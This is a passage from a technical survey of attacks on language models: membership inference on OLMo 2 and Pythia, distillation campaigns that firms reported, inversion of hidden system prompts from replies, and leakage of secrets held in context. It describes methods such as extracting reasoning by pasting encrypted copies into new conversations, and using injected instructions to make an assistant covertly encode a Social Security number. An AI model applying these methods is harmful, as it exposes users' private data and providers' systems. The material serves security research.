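*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested membership in a real developer's training process. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and their order. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining with some texts replaced. For the replacements, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's original model served as a near-perfect reference because it had trained on the same data except for the replacements.

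Training raised the average per-token logprob of documents inserted once by 0.022 more than that of their partners. The inserted document gained more in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. The table shows how well different tests could detect it.

| Test | Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 |
| Min-K%++ | None | 0.559 |
| Difference in loss | Published model from before this stage | 0.603 |
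| Difference in loss | Model retrained with the data in another order | 0.745 |
| Difference in loss | The original model | 0.767 |

The small advantage of Min-K%++ may come from standardising the logprobs rather than from selecting improbable tokens. A test that used all the tokens and subtracted the expected logprob at every position did slightly better, at 0.566.

Even with the ideal reference, the test detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, more than 99 out of every 100 documents it flagged would be non-members. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Setting a separate cutoff for each source helped more. With this change, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

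Much of the problem comes from the rest of the training data. Papers the researchers never inserted gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 a paper gained from its own inclusion, probably because 90% of the inserted tokens came from other papers. Comparing a model with a reference may therefore show only that the model trained on similar documents.

Testing a whole collection is easier because the random differences between documents average out. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. With the published earlier model as the reference, the same chance required 87 pairs. Matching is essential because systematic differences don't average out. When the researchers compared StackExchange posts with 13 papers that weren't in the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than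 99.9% of the time.

Later training didn't erase the evidence. After the developer's full recipe for turning the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

### What gradients and attention add

Anyone with the weights can compute the gradient g of the loss on a candidate text. One small training step of size η on that text would lower its loss by about

$$\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$$

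Training has already adjusted the model to lower its loss on the texts in the training data, so their gradients tend to be smaller. But easy text also has small gradients, so gradient size needs the same kind of correction as the loss. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) instead measures how gradients shift the model's internal features.

Access to the weights does not guarantee a better result. MoPe, one of the attacks Wang and colleagues tested, makes small changes to the model's parameters and measures how the loss changes. On their clean split, its AUC was between 0.487 and 0.504, about the same as random guessing.

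AttenMIA, an attack by Zaree and colleagues, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers expected these weights to be more concentrated for members. They measure how the weights change from one layer to the next, and when the attacker drops tokens, replaces them or puts an unrelated text in front. They then train a small neural network on examples labelled as members and non-members. The Pythia rows in the table use MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile.

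| Texts | Model | AUC, loss | AUC, attention | Members caught at 1% false positives, loss | Members caught at 1% false positives, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 0.68 | 1.00 | 4.8% | 87.9% |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia | Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| MIMIR, GitHub | Pythia 6.9B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 48.8% | 95.4% |
| MIMIR, average of seven sources | Pythia 6.9B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 16.9% | 51.4% |

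These gains are large, but the benchmarks don't show that they come from detecting membership. Das and colleagues nearly solved WikiMIA from word choice alone. AttenMIA's classifier trains on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so it could learn to recognise old and new topics from their attention patterns. The loss test can't learn from labels this way. A fair comparison would include a classifier trained on the words alone, but Zaree and colleagues did not report one.

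MIMIR has no deliberate gap in dates, but some versions of it exclude non-members that overlap with the training data. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that word-based classifiers reach AUCs of up to 0.86 on some of its splits. Zaree and colleagues don't say which version they used, but their loss results suggest a filtered one. They report AUCs of 0.70 for medical papers and 0.88 for code. On a closely related model of the same size, Duan and colleagues got 0.504 and 0.672 without filtering.

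The explanation for the attack is also unsettled. Zaree and colleagues say in one place that changing a text shifts the model's attention more if the text was in the training data, and in another that the attention stays more stable.

They also tried a task that doesn't depend on these benchmarks. GPT-2 continued 14,000 short openings from web pages, and they checked whether the continuations most similar to the real pages got high scores. The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best older method. But they computed it only on the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations, which tends to inflate a correlation. One of their two examples is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue without having memorised that page.

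Another study suggests that attention patterns may reveal more about a text's topic than about its membership in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Each group of attention features improved the attack's AUC by less than 0.003. An attack using only attention features had an AUC of 0.525 when moved to a new domain. These models differ from the ones AttenMIA attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence. Running AttenMIA on the clean split by Wang and colleagues or on the OLMo pairs would be a more direct test.

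### Why fine-tuned models are easier to test

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and often private dataset, such as a hospital's notes. Developers commonly make several passes over this data, which makes membership much easier to detect. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. In another, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they made two passes over half the texts instead of one pass over all of them.

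Banaei and colleagues also found that papers were easier to detect when they were inserted into the training data more often. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are uncertain because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. Both experiments concern pretraining, but Duan and colleagues note that many earlier successes against fine-tuned models involved more than ten passes over the data.

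Fine-tuning also makes it easier to find a reference model. If a company fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can download the original, which differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two models, concentrating on tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. In the sentence about Maria, both models might predict "in" correctly, which is little evidence of membership. If neither predicts "Oslo", but the fine-tuned model gives it a much higher probability than the original does, the sentence may have been in the private data.

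An attacker must still distinguish texts that were in the training data from texts that only resemble them. A model fine-tuned on one hospital's notes will probably give a lower loss to all notes in that hospital's style, including those of patients who weren't in the data. The hospital can measure how much lower the loss is for notes in the training data by leaving out a random set of notes before training and comparing the two groups. It can also limit what any such test reveals by training with differential privacy. An outsider rarely has comparable notes that are known to have been left out, and without them can't tell how low a loss has to be to justify claiming that a note was in the training data.

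## What can be inferred from the final text alone

Most outsiders see only a model's replies. An attacker with this access can still estimate the hidden probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. The number of replies needed is a rough measure of how much work an interface adds for the attacker by withholding the probabilities.

### What a probability costs in samples

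If a token has probability p and the attacker collects n replies, the share of replies that contain the token estimates p with a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

If a token has probability 0.0001, estimating that probability to within 10% from sampled replies takes about a million replies for a roughly two-in-three chance of success, and about four million for a 95% chance. An interface that returns the token's logprob gives the probability in one query. If the interface returns only text but accepts a logit bias, the halving method finds the probability in about ten queries.

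An attacker can use the same million replies to estimate probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, but most tokens less likely than one in a million won't appear in them. This rules out attacks on the output layer, because measuring the hidden dimension takes thousands of precise logits from each prompt. The software must also sample from the full distribution, because any unlikely tokens it discards before sampling will never appear, however many replies the attacker collects.

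Choosing between a few known possibilities takes far fewer replies. In the earlier example of the limping dog and the leaking boiler, the first token of the reply was "Poor" with probability 0.002 for the dog and 0.00003 for the boiler. An attacker who collected 1,500 replies would have a 95% chance of seeing "Poor" at least once for the dog and a 4% chance for the boiler. Longer replies also help the attacker, because each additional token is another sample that may depend on the secret.

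### Learning from text and from probabilities

A thief who can't compute a model's weights can still imitate the model by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. If the teacher's probabilities for the next token are p and the student's are q, the student can minimise one of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log q_y$$

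The first needs the whole probability vector. The second needs only y, the token the teacher actually wrote.

In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student starts with 1/3 for each token. The gradient of the first loss with respect to the student's logits is q − p, or (−0.332, 0.088, 0.243), so training raises the first logit and lowers the other two. When the student trains on text, the gradient depends on the token drawn. If the teacher writes the second token, the gradient is (0.333, −0.667, 0.333), and training wrongly lowers the first logit.

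Averaged over many draws, the gradient from training a student on sampled text equals the gradient from training it on the teacher's full probabilities. A student trained on text therefore moves toward the same result, but with more noise, and it learns slowly about rare tokens. This holds only if the text is sampled from the teacher's unaltered probabilities. Text generated at temperature 0 shows the teacher's most likely token at each step but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

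In theory, the gap between copying a model from its logits and copying it from its text can be far larger than sampling noise alone would explain. Golowich and colleagues' noisy parity example suggests that some models are easy to copy from logits but practically impossible to copy from random text samples. But for someone who wants the copy to produce working code or correct proofs, having many good answers to learn from probably matters more than knowing the exact probabilities of alternative outputs.

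### What the distillation campaigns took

The distillation campaigns that AI companies have described targeted models' text outputs. In testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which attributed over 16 million distillation attempts from more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

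Later campaigns concentrated on hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Providers hide these steps from customers because they can contain information the answer leaves out. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation.

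Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes attempts to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that followed one extraction pattern. OpenAI gives customers' software an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request. Some operators moved that copy into a different conversation and asked a model there to write it out. Nobody broke the encryption, and OpenAI gave no success rate.

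The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

Both companies report that new defences work well. In October 2026, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less reasoning than before, with false alarms in under 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Its measures include account bans, charges for blocked queries, and classifiers that block extraction attempts. Anthropic also says that on its newest models, a block of encrypted reasoning works only for the account that created it or a linked one.

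In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an internal test with automated attackers that adapted to the defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

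OpenAI's figure is a success rate for attacks it ran itself, while Anthropic's is an estimate of what real distillers obtained. Anthropic's estimate can only include extraction that the company noticed. Neither figure covers distillation from ordinary answers, which a provider can't hide from paying customers.

None of these accounts mentions logits, but that is only weak evidence that logits are useless for distillation. OpenAI's recent reasoning models appear not to return logprobs, so distillers may have had none to collect.

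OpenAI also ran a controlled comparison, though between two kinds of text. It trained one copy of a student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on what users see from the same teacher, including summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with smaller amounts. Exact reasoning therefore helps, but less than the effort put into stealing and guarding it might suggest.

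A provider can also make its visible text less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks tokens when it writes out its reasoning. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on this text did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary samples from a teacher with the same accuracy. The method can also reduce the teacher's accuracy, so the provider has to decide how much of a reduction to accept.

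### Recovering the prompt from replies

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced output2prompt, which trains an inverter to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the combined text of many replies generated from it. The replies come from ordinary questions, so a provider has no suspicious request to block. The method also worked on system prompts from real applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. The recovered prompts often differed from the originals in wording but had similar meanings, which may be enough for a competitor to clone an application.

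*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* presents a method that needs less training data because it reuses the attacked model. A small encoder turns the replies into vectors, which the attacker feeds to the model in place of token embeddings, and the model then writes the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, then to produce vectors from which the model can write the correct prompt. The method matched output2prompt with 20% to 30% of the data, but the attacker needs the model's weights.

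The study compared both methods with the original probability-based inverter by Morris and colleagues, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column gives GPT-4o's score out of 100 for how well each recovered system prompt matched the original.

| Method | Input | Token F1, user prompts | User prompts recovered exactly (%) | Token F1, system prompts | GPT-4o score, system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
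| Original inverter | Next-token probabilities | 51.7 | 0.05 | 41.8 | 21.6 |
| output2prompt | Text | 60.2 | 4.0 | 49.9 | 79.2 |
| Latent-space method | Text, with the model's weights | 65.9 | 10.4 | 53.3 | 94.2 |

Morris and colleagues' inverter, which uses probabilities, may have done worse in this table because it had too little training data. Here it had 15,000 training prompts from each collection. When Morris and colleagues trained it on over two million, it recovered 23% of prompts exactly from the same model. The table therefore doesn't establish that text reveals more than probabilities.

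Nazir and colleagues' tests compare the two kinds of inverter more fairly, because both were trained on the same, much larger dataset. PILS, which uses logprobs, exactly recovered more than twice as many familiar prompts as the text-only inverter, but the text-only inverter transferred better to another model.

Attackers who see only the final text recover meaning much better than exact wording. Even the latent-space method, which scored 94 for meaning, recovered only 0.4% of system prompts word for word.

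Making replies more random gives little protection. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the latent-space method's token F1 only from 60 to 55. Adding noise to the model's first layer worked better, but even the best compromise lowered the quality of the model's normal output by about 8%.

### Secret numbers in ordinary answers

An assistant may have a user's calendar, passwords or health records in its context while it writes to someone else. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such secrets affect replies that never mention them. They gave eight commercial models a random number, told them never to reveal it, and then asked for harmless things such as a list of random numbers. All eight refused every direct request for the secret.

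The attacker first gives secrets of its own choosing to the same public model and collects the replies. It then trains a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the replies, and applies the decoder to replies from the assistant that holds the real secret.

With two-digit secrets, the attack recovered every tested number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% of the numbers from Claude and 44% from Gemini. With eight digits, the best result was on Gemini, with 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% for guessing. These are the best results across many request types and several decoders, so an attacker who had to choose a request type and decoder in advance might do worse. All the two-digit test values also appeared in the decoder's training data, but only five of the 98 four-digit values did.

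Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, meaning that a model avoids writing the number it must protect. Suppose a model picks 1,000 numbers uniformly at random from 00 to 99, except that it avoids the secret. Any other number has a 0.004% chance of never appearing, so if 47 is missing, it is almost certainly the secret. Real models write some numbers more often than others, which is why the attacker needs a decoder trained on the same model.

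More forceful instructions can make this worse. On Claude, the decoder got 64% of digits right under a long confidentiality policy but only 5% under a one-line request to keep the number private. On Gemini, the wording hardly mattered. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more. This pattern comes mainly from the difference between leaky and resistant models, and it gives little information about how the leaky ones rank.

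Suppression of digits is only part of the explanation. In a separate test with real users' prompts and one-digit secrets, the researchers deleted every digit from Claude's replies and still identified the secret 61% of the time, using only a numerical summary of the text's meaning. For GPT-5.4, they identified it 41% of the time from the length of the reply alone.

### When secret numbers stayed hidden

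GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable when secrets had four digits or more. Creative writing, recipes and multi-turn conversations revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets on any model. Almost all the leakage came from requests for lists or tables of numbers the same length as the secret, which few people would send to someone else's assistant by accident.

The secret was also harder to recover when the context contained other numbers. In those tests, the attack recovered between 0.3% and 2.3% of four-digit secrets on Claude and Gemini. This is at least 30 times better than guessing but far below the headline rate of 82%, although the two tests may not have used equally strong decoders. The attack also works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the model has been told to protect that particular value.

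The attacker pays for preparation only once per model. For two-digit secrets, about 4,000 queries were enough, and they cost $54 for Claude and $209 for Gemini. The attack behind the 82% result took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000.

Facts about people were harder to infer from the text than numbers. The researchers gave Claude a random selection of memories about one fictional user and asked for routine texts, such as an email explaining changes in productivity. Their classifier detected 64% of the memories that were in the context but also flagged about 32% of those that weren't. When the false alarm rate was held to 2.4%, it detected 14%, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for explicit mentions of them. The texts therefore carried a small signal about the memories, though the test covered only one user's profile.

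An attacker who can insert instructions can learn much more from the final text. In simulated personal assistants, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the model encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its reply. They recovered the whole number in 74% of trials on Claude and 41% on Gemini. Claude also wrote the number out openly in nearly every trial, while Gemini never did. An ordinary filter could catch a number written openly.

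### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and chose the one written with a given secret. The secret word did not appear in any story, but the subject often revealed it. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

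The next table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

A score well below 50% also means that the stories reveal information. When Claude had to avoid everything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. For GPT-5.4 in the last column, a reader who always switched to the other story would be right 91% of the time. But the reader must know which instruction the model received, because the same strategy would fail on most of the stories in the middle column.

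Choosing between two stories is also an easy test. When the reader had to name the secret with up to 20 guesses, it succeeded for 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6 but only one by GPT-5.4. Secret words drawn at random from a list of common nouns were harder to detect than those the researchers chose, with scores of 60% to 70% for the four models that leaked most.

Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told nearly the same joke whatever the secret word was. Claude Opus 4.6 told one about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Essays leaked only on Llama 4. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while leakage from a 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%. Holtzman and West suggest that a secret matters most when the model has many free choices to make and little else in the prompt to guide them.

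This can be consistent with the finding that creative writing hid secret numbers, because a story can easily turn to violins or lighthouses, whereas the number 47 suggests no particular plot. A decoy also helped hide the secret. When the researchers told Llama 4 to focus on a second word, readers could no longer detect the real secret, but they detected the decoy 71% of the time.

### Testing for training data without probabilities

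The membership tests in the previous section need the logprob of every token in the candidate text. Someone who sees only replies could estimate each one by prompting the model many times with the text that precedes the token and counting how often the reply begins with that token.

For the invented sentence "Maria keeps bees in Oslo", estimating the probability of each of the five words to within 10% would take about 23,000 replies, nearly two-thirds of them for "Maria". The estimated average loss would then have a standard error of about 0.045. In the experiment on OLMo 2, when a document was included once in the training data, its average logprob rose by only 0.022 more than its partner's, so the sampling error would hide a typical effect.

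This error averages out over longer texts, but a 500-token document with similar probabilities would take over two million replies. One very unlikely token could require millions more. The tester would still have to distinguish members from texts that are merely easy to predict.

Verbatim extraction is a simpler test, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a document and checks whether it continues with the original wording. At temperature 0, the model reproduces the passage if the correct token is the most probable one at every step, even if its probability is only 0.6. With random sampling, the model reproduces a 50-token passage in full 61% of the time if each correct token has a probability of 0.99, but only 0.5% of the time if each has a probability of 0.9.

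A long exact match between a model's output and a passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, unless the text is predictable or was already in the prompt. The lack of a match is weak evidence that the passage was absent, because a model can train on a document without becoming able to reproduce it. Logprobs can help detect some of these cases.

### Text and numbers side by side

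In the table below, only the two rows on hidden prompts come from the same test. The other rows cover different models and tasks, and show roughly how much each kind of access allows.

| Target | What the attacker sees | Best measured result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Logprobs, with logit bias | Output layer of OpenAI's babbage, apart from an unknown matrix | $12 |
| Model | Text | An imitation, without the weights | Over 16 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic reported |
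| Hidden prompt | Logprobs from 64 steps | 51% recovered exactly | Thousands of logprobs per step, after training an inverter |
| Hidden prompt | Text | 21% recovered exactly | Ordinary replies, after training an inverter |
| Image in the context | Top 20 logits | Object's colour right 48% of the time (chance 12%) | Up to about 5,000 labelled examples |
| Four-digit secret in the context | Text | 82% recovered exactly | 200,000 queries, or about $5,000, once per model |
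| Membership in the training data | Logprobs and an ideal reference model | AUC of 0.767 | One reading of the text by each model |
| Membership in the training data | Text | Average loss of a five-word sentence to within about 0.045 (calculated, not measured) | About 23,000 replies |
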